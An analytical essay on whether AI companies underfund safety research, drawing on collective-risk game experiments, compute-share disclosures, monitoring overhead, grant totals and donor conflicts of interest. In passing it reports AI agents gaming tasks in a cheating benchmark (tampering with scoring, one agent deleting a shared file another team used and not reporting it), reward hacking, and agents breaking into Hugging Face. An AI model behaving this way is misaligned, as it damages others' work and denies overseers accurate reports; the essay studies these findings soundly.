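The externality is easier to study in collective-risk games, in which a group must pay for a shared protection or face a shared loss. Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the original game in 2008 as a model of climate change. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that six players each started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they hadn't contributed. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

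A player who gave a fair share of €20 would keep €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody gave, each player would keep €36 on average when the risk was 10%, but only €4 when it was 90%. Giving was therefore clearly worthwhile at 90% risk, yet only about half the groups facing that risk reached the target.

Results vary a good deal between versions of the game. Every group succeeded when the researchers behind *Resource heterogeneity* repeated the game with a 90% risk, according to the review of earlier work in *The Role of Competition, Earned Money and Personal Characteristics in Climate Games* (Mokos, Vásárhelyi and colleagues, 2024). The review suggests that this was because the money went to a specific reforestation project.

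It also matters whether people know how much protection is enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, and every chip bought gave each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few, each member lost about €15. When the students knew that 150 chips would be enough, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, none of 20 groups did. The groups with a known target bought about 150 chips on average, and the others fewer than 80. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

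The prices explain most of this. Once a group with an uncertain target had bought 100 chips, each further chip cut the chance of the loss by one percentage point. Including the €0.05, each of these chips was worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the person who paid €1 for it. The students still made pledges, but in the groups that didn't know the target, about four in five gave less than they had pledged.

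Safety research resembles the uncertain version, because nobody knows how much of it would be enough. But the collapse in contributions depended on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If each student had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, an expensive chip would have been worth just over €1 to its buyer, so even a selfish student would have had a reason to buy it. A company that expects to lose everything in a catastrophe has a stronger motive to pay for safety research than these students had to buy chips, although it would still ignore most of the harm to other people.

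### Adding competition to a shared danger

Mokos and colleagues came closest to testing whether competition makes people less willing to pay for protection. They put 288 people into 48 groups of six and gave each person about €8. If a group missed its contribution target, its members lost some of their remaining money. In half the groups, everyone kept 50%. In the competitive groups, the two richest players kept 90%, the middle two 50% and the poorest two 10%, so anyone who had contributed more than the others was worse off if the group failed.

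Without competition, 75% of groups reached the target, compared with 50% with competition. If competition had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven (p = 0.135). With only 24 groups in each condition, the data are compatible both with no effect and with a gap of 50 percentage points.

Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the competitive rule also reduced the financial penalty for failure. Tied players all received the higher percentage, so six players who contributed nothing would each have kept 90% of their money, compared with 50% under the ordinary rule. Few people tried to exploit this. Of the 144 players in the competitive groups, 6 contributed nothing throughout, the same number as in the other groups.

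Competition can also increase spending on protection if that is what people compete over. In *Effects of Intergroup Competition on the Collective Risk Dilemma*, Guerra, Ferreira and colleagues recruited 200 people online to play in teams of three, and in some versions gave a bonus to the team that contributed most. The average contribution was 140 units without the contest, 170 with a bonus of €0.50 a player and 180 with a bonus of €2. The target was only 120, so the extra contributions were more than the teams needed. This fits Tsoy's argument about businesses that compete by having fewer accidents, but it gives no reason to expect the same of companies that compete on speed.

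The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* reports a newer climate game by Milinski and Stefania Innocenti in which even repeated damage didn't reliably strengthen collective action. Smaller AI accidents, similarly, might not prompt companies to spend more on safety before a large one. But a real accident would bring publicity and perhaps new laws, so it could have more effect than a loss in a laboratory game.

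### Role-playing the race

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game about developing very powerful AI. Teams play as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort among projects, some of which make AI safer. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI in the game, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

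Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reviewed 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Teams playing companies often stressed safety when they spoke to governments but gave it low priority in their own research. Those aiming to build the most advanced AI either left safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the deploying team a chance to delay because of safety concerns, and no team took it. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, somebody often broke the agreement.

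The players knew about the danger. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. This is some evidence that knowing about a risk doesn't stop people from taking it when they are in a race.

But the game's design encourages racing. Its designers gave teams victory conditions and built the game so that companies would get ahead of governments unless the governments acted early. Teams also often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when they had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting, whereas a real company that delays a release can still release the system next month.

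The evidence also comes from the memories of three facilitators, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators had helped design the game, decided the results of many moves and wrote the paper with one colleague. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these biases. Role-play can reveal possibilities that a simple experiment would leave out, such as a government attacking the leading company's computers, but it can't show how likely a real company is to neglect safety.

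### An experiment on safety funding itself

No published experiment appears to have tested whether competition makes people spend less on AI safety research. Such an experiment would need players to divide scarce resources between speed and safety, as companies do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

For example, three players could each run a company and divide its budget between capability and safety research in every round. The experimenters would vary two rules independently. The prize would go either to whoever finished first or to all three equally, and an accident would wipe out the earnings of either everyone or only the company that caused it. The four resulting versions of the game would separate the effect of the contest from that of the externality, as Gan did in theory. The main measure would be the share of each player's total budget spent on safety. To avoid the difficulty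 in Mokos and colleagues' design, the total prize and the total loss from an accident would have to be the same in every version.

A further comparison could separate the two senses of outer-loop failure. Some players would be able to buy a safeguard they knew worked, while others could only fund research that might find one. If competition reduced spending on research but not on the finished safeguard, broad failures would be the more likely result of a race.

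The experiment would have to be fairly large. If the true effect were as big as the gap Mokos and colleagues saw, with 75% of groups succeeding versus 50%, researchers would need about 60 groups in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Four versions with three players to a group would take about 720 people, only about one and a half times as many as Fernández Domingos and Han recruited.

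Volunteers playing for a few pounds are a poor guide to how much a company would cut its safety budget, but they could still show whether the contest, the externality or both reduce safety spending. Repeating the experiment with people who manage research budgets would show whether experience changes the results.

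## How much computing power and staff AI companies give to safety

Only a company's records can show how much safety research it does, and few of those records are public. The clearest figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20, 2026.

### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic released the estimate on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research is now done by AI systems, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

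According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Anthropic's 6% estimate excludes research that improves both safety and capabilities. It also excludes the compute used to run Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse. Anthropic therefore considers the estimate conservative. It adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so a small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a small effort.

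These are reasonable points, but Anthropic made the estimate, defined the categories and chose which week to measure. It calls the measurements prototypes and acknowledges that comparing companies would require a common method and independent checks. It also plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor the numbers on their own.

The share of research chips used for safety in a single week may not be typical. Suppose safety projects normally use 6 of every 100 chips. The share would fall to 3% in a week when a large training run borrowed three of those six, and rise to 12% in a week when a safety team borrowed six more for a big experiment. One week also can't show a trend, so it can't test the race models' prediction that a company will cut back on safety when a rival draws close. That would take a year or more of weekly figures to compare with rivals' releases.

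News reports disagree about what a second figure in the disclosure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. The two reports agree on the 6% figure.

### How the total changes the share

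Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute only. If research takes half of all compute, safety research gets 3% of the total (0.06 × 0.5). The real proportion is probably somewhat higher. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock-market listing (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. If research took 65%, safety research got 3.9% of the total.

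Gan's takeoff model assumes a slightly higher share for safety research, 5% of total compute, but the difference hardly matters. By Gan's formula, lowering the share from 5% to 3% would increase the time a company needs to halve the hazard from about eight months to nine.

Safety's share of compute looks less modest in dollars. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Safety's share of 3% to 3.9% would be $300 million to $390 million, assuming that the July week was typical and that safety compute costs as much as any other. At that rate, safety research would take about four months to use the $433 million that Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in 2023.

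A company whose total resources are growing can greatly expand its safety research while giving it the same share of computing power and staff, or a smaller one. The share is better evidence of the company's priorities and the amount is better evidence of how much safety research it can do, but neither shows whether that research is enough.

A company also has some freedom to choose the most flattering total. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for regular disclosures, give an invented example of what a company might report. Capability research takes 64% of its compute, other research 4%, customers 21% and safeguard classifiers 4%, while 7% is idle. If all the "other research" is safety research, the same company could report any of these figures:

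| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4.0% |
| Safety research | Compute in use | 4.3% |
| Safety research | Research compute | 5.9% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8.0% |
| Safety research and classifiers | Research and classifier compute | 11.1% |

### OpenAI's 20% for monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that a new monitoring system would add about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system covers OpenAI's riskiest work and that the company won't bill customers for it. The announcement came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and after tests in which the company couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached its "critical" threshold for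 cyber risk.

OpenAI's 20% is a proportion of the compute used by the work under monitoring, so the figures don't show that OpenAI devotes over three times as much to safety as Anthropic. If that work uses 10 of every 100 chips, the monitors need two more. If it uses all 100, they need another 20, a sixth of the new total. The figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of its compute to alignment research.

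A monitor watches a working system and may stop a dangerous action, but it protects only while the company keeps it running, and it needs more resources as it covers more work. Research, by contrast, produces lasting knowledge that can be applied to other systems. In the terms of Gan's model, research adds to the stock of safety knowledge, while monitoring is closer to a safety tax on each job.

Successful research might even reduce total safety spending. If researchers found a way to monitor equally well with 5% extra compute instead of 20%, the company would use three quarters less compute for monitoring and could extend it to much more of its work. The saving would look like a cut in the safety budget if monitoring and research were counted together.

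Neither figure counts time lost to safety work. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. The race models predict that time is what companies will be least willing to give up. OpenAI paid for the monitors and accepted the delay, which is evidence that it will bear a substantial safety tax, at least after a public accident.

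People's attention may be harder to expand than computing power. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time monitors checked more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system, which reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

### Which research counts as safety research

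Anthropic's 6% figure leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and this could easily matter more than which total the 6% is measured against. For example, a team might stop a coding agent from writing code that works only on its tests. This makes the agent safer, but it also makes it a better programmer, which the company can use to build the next model faster. Under Anthropic's rule, none of this team's compute counts as safety research.

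Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a similar rule for a different purpose. They want to slow AI development by limiting the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, and a limit needs a definition of what it covers. Their definition has to meet three tests:

- Restricting the activities it covers would slow AI progress substantially.
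- It would still do so if companies adjusted or relabelled their projects to escape it.
- Reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it.

The simplest acceptable definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can put their remaining compute into safety. They also want outsiders to keep access to models, because this spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, among other things. They count doubtful cases as capability work because they think wrongly exempting a project that speeds up AI is much worse than wrongly including a harmless one. They stress that the definition is an imperfect measure of what advances capabilities.

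A strict rule that counts no mixed work as safety is sensible for a limit, because one large exemption could defeat the limit. The rule is less suitable for judging whether a company neglects safety, because every doubtful case makes the safety share look smaller. If a company's research compute is 6% narrow safety work, 14% mixed work and 80% purely capability work, the strict rule gives a safety share of 6%, while a rule that counts all mixed work as safety gives 20%. Readers could work out both figures if the company reported mixed work separately.

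Either rule would also influence what companies do. A generous rule would encourage them to relabel capability research as safety research, which Dean and Larsen list among the evasions that worry them most. A strict rule would give companies that want a good safety figure a reason to avoid alignment work that also improves their products, even though rivals would adopt that kind of work most readily.

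Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. This does little harm for their purpose, but measuring safety effort by compute misses most conceptual research. Somebody who spends a year working out why a proposed alignment method would fail may need little more than a laptop.

### Staff, publications and grades

A count of safety staff would include that person, but there appear to be no public counts that use the same definition across the leading companies. Such counts would have similar problems. If a company has 3,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, and 100 of the researchers work on safety, its safety share is 10% of researchers or 3.3% of employees.

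Staff and compute figures would be more useful together. If those 100 people used 6% of the research compute, each would have a little over half as much as the average colleague. Their work may need less compute, or they may often have to wait for chips. Records of how often the company refused or delayed their requests would show which, and would be better evidence of underfunding than safety's share of either staff or compute.

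Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of safety effort as AI takes over more of the research. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A small safety team with plenty of compute for its agents might now accomplish more than a large team without it.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published what share of their computing power goes to safety, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek may not have either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total computing power of five American developers, but its figures combine research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's total at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Anthropic's at the end of 2025 at probably more than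 1 million. The totals for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are less clear because their parent companies also use chips for other work.

Publications are easier to count than computing power or staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by the volume of their publications, but calls the link between this measure and the actual amount of safety research dubious. Companies have good reasons to publish safety findings and keep capability findings secret. If a company runs 50 safety projects and 950 capability projects, and publishes results from all the safety projects but only 50 of the capability projects, safety makes up half of its publications but only 5% of its projects.

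Outside graders look at a wider range of evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, gives companies letter grades. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranks it first in five of six areas, with OpenAI first in risk assessment. Google DeepMind is also in the top three. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

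The grades are based on transparency, safety frameworks, technical research and governance, so they give some indication of how seriously a company takes safety, but they don't measure spending. A company can improve its transparency by publishing documents it already has, without moving any computing power or staff to safety work. A secretive company with a large safety team might get low grades.

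### Whether cheating rates reveal priorities

Because AI companies keep most of their spending private, outsiders might try to infer their choices from how their models behave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that was told to free space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

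Gray Swan tested 20 models. The rates below come from its tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
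| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI (also called SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These differences could reflect developers' priorities. A developer can reduce cheating by repairing training tasks that reward it, searching for shortcuts before release and holding a model back until it cheats less, each of which takes staff, compute or time. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Developers also have a safety reason to fund this work. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

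But Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. That gap is wider than the one between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7, so a single level of concern for safety at each company can't explain the results. The results also don't match the Future of Life Institute's ranking very well, since Google DeepMind is in the top three but made the model that cheated most.

Differences in ability probably explain part of the gap. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that scores the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a stronger model will cheat less than a weaker one on the same 25 scenarios, even if their developers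 took equal care.

A model's price and purpose also matter. Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models, and a developer may give a model meant for quick, simple jobs less training as an agent. This could still be a choice to neglect safety. The result was a strict outer-loop failure if Google had a method that would have stopped Gemini 3.8 Flash from cheating and left it out to save money, but not if Google found the method only while building Gemini 4. The cheating rates are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one happened.

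The small differences near the top of the table mean even less. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Testers also define cheating differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. Its automated monitor may miss some cases, so the report treats its rates as lower bounds.

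Businesses that set up AI agents can also help prevent cheating. In the tests for the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that made the environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without making the agents less successful at their tasks. This implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. A business that sets up an agent carelessly may therefore see much more cheating than one that uses the same model carefully.

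Even if a company clearly paid to reduce cheating, it may have done so to keep its customers, as in Tsoy's model of business incentives, and may have done nothing about rare, catastrophic faults. Researchers could infer developers' priorities from cheating rates only if they compared models of similar ability, price and purpose, and had dated records of which fixes each developer had available and which it left out.

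## Who else pays for safety research: foundations and governments

Foundations and governments can pay for safety research that AI companies have no reason to fund. They don't sell AI models, so they lose no customers by funding slow work or giving the results to every company. Coefficient Giving, the largest foundation in the field, says in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it funds safety partly because companies have "comparatively weak commercial incentives" to do so. Outside funding can prevent outer-loop failures in the broad sense by supporting research that companies neglect. It can do less about strict failures, because a foundation can't make a company use a method that already exists.

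### What Coefficient Giving has committed

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as a way to give away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so the $351 million was at most 35% of its giving that year.

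Grantees may take years to spend what a funder commits. Coefficient's staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that might be misaligned. If Coefficient counts the whole Epoch grant in 2026, that year's total rises by $68 million, but the grant pays for only about $23 million of work a year. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

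These sums are large for a charity but not for an AI company. If the week Anthropic measured in July 2026 was typical, the compute its safety research used in one quarter was worth about as much as Coefficient committed in all of 2025.

### Money that donors have promised

Much larger sums may come from shareholders in AI companies. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which would be about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard gives. The company matches employees' gifts of equity with more shares, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

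These promises cover all kinds of charity. Pollard mentions several groups hoping for a share, including one that sends cash to poor households and another that studies wild animal welfare. Donors may also give less than they promise, or give much later. Pollard quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who finds that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI, without saying how it would divide the money between them. The stake is an asset, so its value is a poor guide to how much safety research the foundation will fund.

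Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. If even 5% of the money went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

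Among smaller funders, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invites proposals for about $10 million in grants, offered with Macroscopic Ventures, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Some companies instead give credits that cover compute but not salaries. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, for safety research on models whose parameters are public.

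### Governments, and the little that is known about China

The UK and US governments each started their AI safety institutes with less money than Coefficient granted to Resolution. In 2023 the UK government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These were starting sums, not current annual budgets. Both institutes also spend much of their effort on testing models and advising officials, so only part of their budgets goes to finding new safety methods.

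Nobody appears to have published a figure for AI safety funding in China. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, which tracks Chinese AI safety work, counted 57 research papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Of the 28 main research groups it identified, 20 were at universities, so most of the funding probably comes through ordinary university budgets that don't list AI safety separately.

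Independent researchers seem to be much worse off. EconoTimes quotes the essayist Nick Corvino, who describes their funding as "basically no money". Foreign foundations can't easily fill the gap, because Chinese law requires a foreign nonprofit to register an office or work through a Chinese partner and send the money through that partner's bank account. Chinese charities received about 151 billion yuan in 2023, including 14.6 billion for scientific research, but these statistics have no category for AI safety.

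### What the critics' totals count

Critics of the field also publish funding totals, to argue that a few rich donors have manufactured public fear of AI. The best known come from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and the media. Fortune (2025) reported that by late 2025 Weiss-Blatt had counted more than $1 billion from donors including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt put the total at about $2.9 billion, including both past and projected giving.

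That total is plausible, since Coefficient's own figures for 2024 to 2026 add up to over $1.5 billion if it reaches this year's target. But Weiss-Blatt counts money for efforts to study or reduce "existential risk" from AI, and many of the organisations included campaign for strict regulation or a halt to AI development. The total is therefore a better measure of the movement's size than of its spending on safety research. A tally of announced grants can also exceed what grantees kept, since some recipients of Bankman-Fried's money had to return it after FTX collapsed in 2022.

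A report by the Bull Moose Project, another critic, gives a much larger total of $5.9 billion spent and $37.8 billion pledged. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, quotes the New York Post's account of these figures and calls it deceptive. The $37.8 billion exactly matches the value that Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculates for the Anthropic co-founders' pledge at the company's February 2026 valuation. If the figure comes from that pledge, it includes all the money the founders might eventually give to any cause, such as malaria nets. By the report's own count, candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations together received only $611 million.

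### When the funders own AI shares

The value of this money depends heavily on share prices. The same pledge was worth $37.8 billion at Anthropic's February valuation and $112 billion at the listing price in November, although the founders' promise stayed at 80%.

AI share prices can also fall. If 80% of a pool of money is in AI shares and those shares lose 80% of their value, the pool shrinks by 64% (0.8 × 0.8). A pool that could support $1 billion of grants a year would then support $360 million, about what Coefficient committed in 2025.

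In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely a fall of that size is within two years. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the funding platform Manifund, wrote the questions for a strategy meeting and added comments from about five people, so the document is informed opinion rather than a study. One commenter reported that Claude had estimated 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI. If so, the main funders would all have to cut back at the same time.

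Another commenter suggested that this might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. That would be true if the shares fell because models had stopped improving, since the danger would be further off and safety researchers would have more time. But if the shares fell because cheap rivals had destroyed the leading companies' profits while models went on improving, funding would shrink without any reduction in the danger. Grantees can protect themselves by keeping reserves, and donors can do so by selling shares early, which Anthropic's employees mostly can't do yet. Government budgets don't fall automatically with AI shares, although a deep recession would probably reduce them too.

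### Who would pay for criticism

Donors who own AI shares also have a reason to avoid funding work that could lower those shares' value. Suppose one research group wants to make a company's monitoring cheaper, and another wants to test whether the company should stop training larger models. A donor who works at the company may sincerely prefer the first project. If most donors have similar jobs, the second project may never get funding, even though nobody has tried to suppress it. Any danger it would have uncovered then goes unnoticed, which could lead to an outer-loop failure in the broad sense.

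Transformer, a publication about AI, reports several signs of this conflict. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the organisations that might review its safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but they may still rely on donations from people who own its shares.

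Some organisations limit conflicts of interest by refusing money from certain sources. METR takes none from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The publication Transformer found no published policy on gifts from AI company staff at three other nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety.

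Elmore's accusation doesn't establish why Coefficient said no, since a funder can reject a campaign because it expects the campaign to fail. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which published the accusation, so its grantees don't always keep quiet. Comparing groups that do similar work of similar quality and differ only in how much they criticise the companies their donors own would be more informative. If the critics received less money, that would be good evidence of bias.

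### The inside game and the outside game

In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (2026), AI researcher Raymond Douglas argues that career incentives push people in the same direction as grants. Douglas distinguishes an "inside game" of building trust with AI companies and looking for compromises from an "outside game" of public pressure. People choose between them largely according to what the people around them reward, and Douglas thinks too many choose the inside game.

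Douglas's evidence includes Coefficient's record. One of its largest early grants secured a seat on OpenAI's board, two of Coefficient's senior people later joined Anthropic, and Douglas says it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause. Douglas also points to younger researchers, who prize mentors at the leading companies. Douglas has heard that some apply to safety fellowships mainly as a quick way into a company job, and that others worry about antagonising Anthropic.

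This is also informed opinion, and much of it rests on impressions and reports from unnamed people. The examples show that an ambitious researcher has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies, but not that the field would achieve more by confronting them. That depends on what public pressure can accomplish.

There is a good case for working with the companies. They have the training records, unreleased models and computing power that much safety research needs, and only they can put a new method into their products. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. A group with no working relationship with OpenAI might have had to rely on news reports. Joe Carlsmith was one of the people who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith describes the new job as helping to design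 Claude's character, which outsiders can criticise but can't change directly.

Karnofsky, quoted in Transformer, makes a related argument for helping "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Such measures have a low safety tax, but Dung and Mai's analysis suggests that alignment methods with a low safety tax tend to fail under the same conditions as one another. Insiders are well placed to improve those methods, but would struggle to win acceptance for one that would delay a release by six months. To do that, they would probably need outside pressure or a common rule that delayed every company equally.

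### Is money still what the field lacks?

Several grantmakers say that staff time is now scarcer than money. Coefficient says that "the main thing preventing us from scaling our impact is staff time", and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. If they gave out $1 billion a year between them, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to reach anyone because there are so few grantmakers. Like Transformer, 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient, so these are not independent opinions.

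The complaint also predates the present boom. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote by early 2025 that a lack of grantmakers had held back its spending for a year or two. Favaloro added that when the organisation looked for projects it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start.

Later events suggest that the supply of such projects wasn't fixed. Coefficient simplified its approvals, encouraged grantees to plan bigger budgets and helped to start new organisations. It now expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024. Only 12 days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. This is evidence that grantmakers' time was a constraint, and that money and attention together can create projects. Most of the new projects have had no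 time to produce results, so it isn't yet clear whether they are as good as the old ones.

Money can also buy some of the other things the field lacks. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for more compute and higher salaries. AI companies are drawing professors and students away from universities (Frazier, 2026, *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*), and higher pay outside the companies might dissuade some of them from joining. If it took an extra $700,000 a year to keep each of 500 researchers out of company jobs, the cost would be $350 million a year, about a third of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. So a funder who says there aren't enough people may mean there aren't enough at the salaries it usually pays. However, companies can refuse access to unreleased models no matter how much a funder offers.

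| What is scarcest | What more money would do | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay for more good research | Funders reject proposals that they rate highly because the budget has run out |
| Grantmakers' time | Pile up unspent | Good proposals wait months for a decision, and hiring a grantmaker speeds them up |
| Researchers | Raise salaries more than staff numbers | Jobs stay empty even at pay close to what companies offer |
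| Compute | Buy larger experiments | Funded teams shrink or postpone experiments for lack of chips |
| Model access | Change little | Teams with staff and money drop projects because a company refuses access |
| Good projects | Pay for weaker research | Independent reviewers rate the newest grants well below earlier ones |

The published evidence fits more than one row. Coefficient expects to keep rejecting "many proposals, even good ones" to concentrate on its most important bets, which could reflect a limited budget, limited staff time or both. Grantmakers also mostly see proposals from people who think they might get funded. An independent researcher in China or a campaigner for a pause could truthfully say that money is what they lack.

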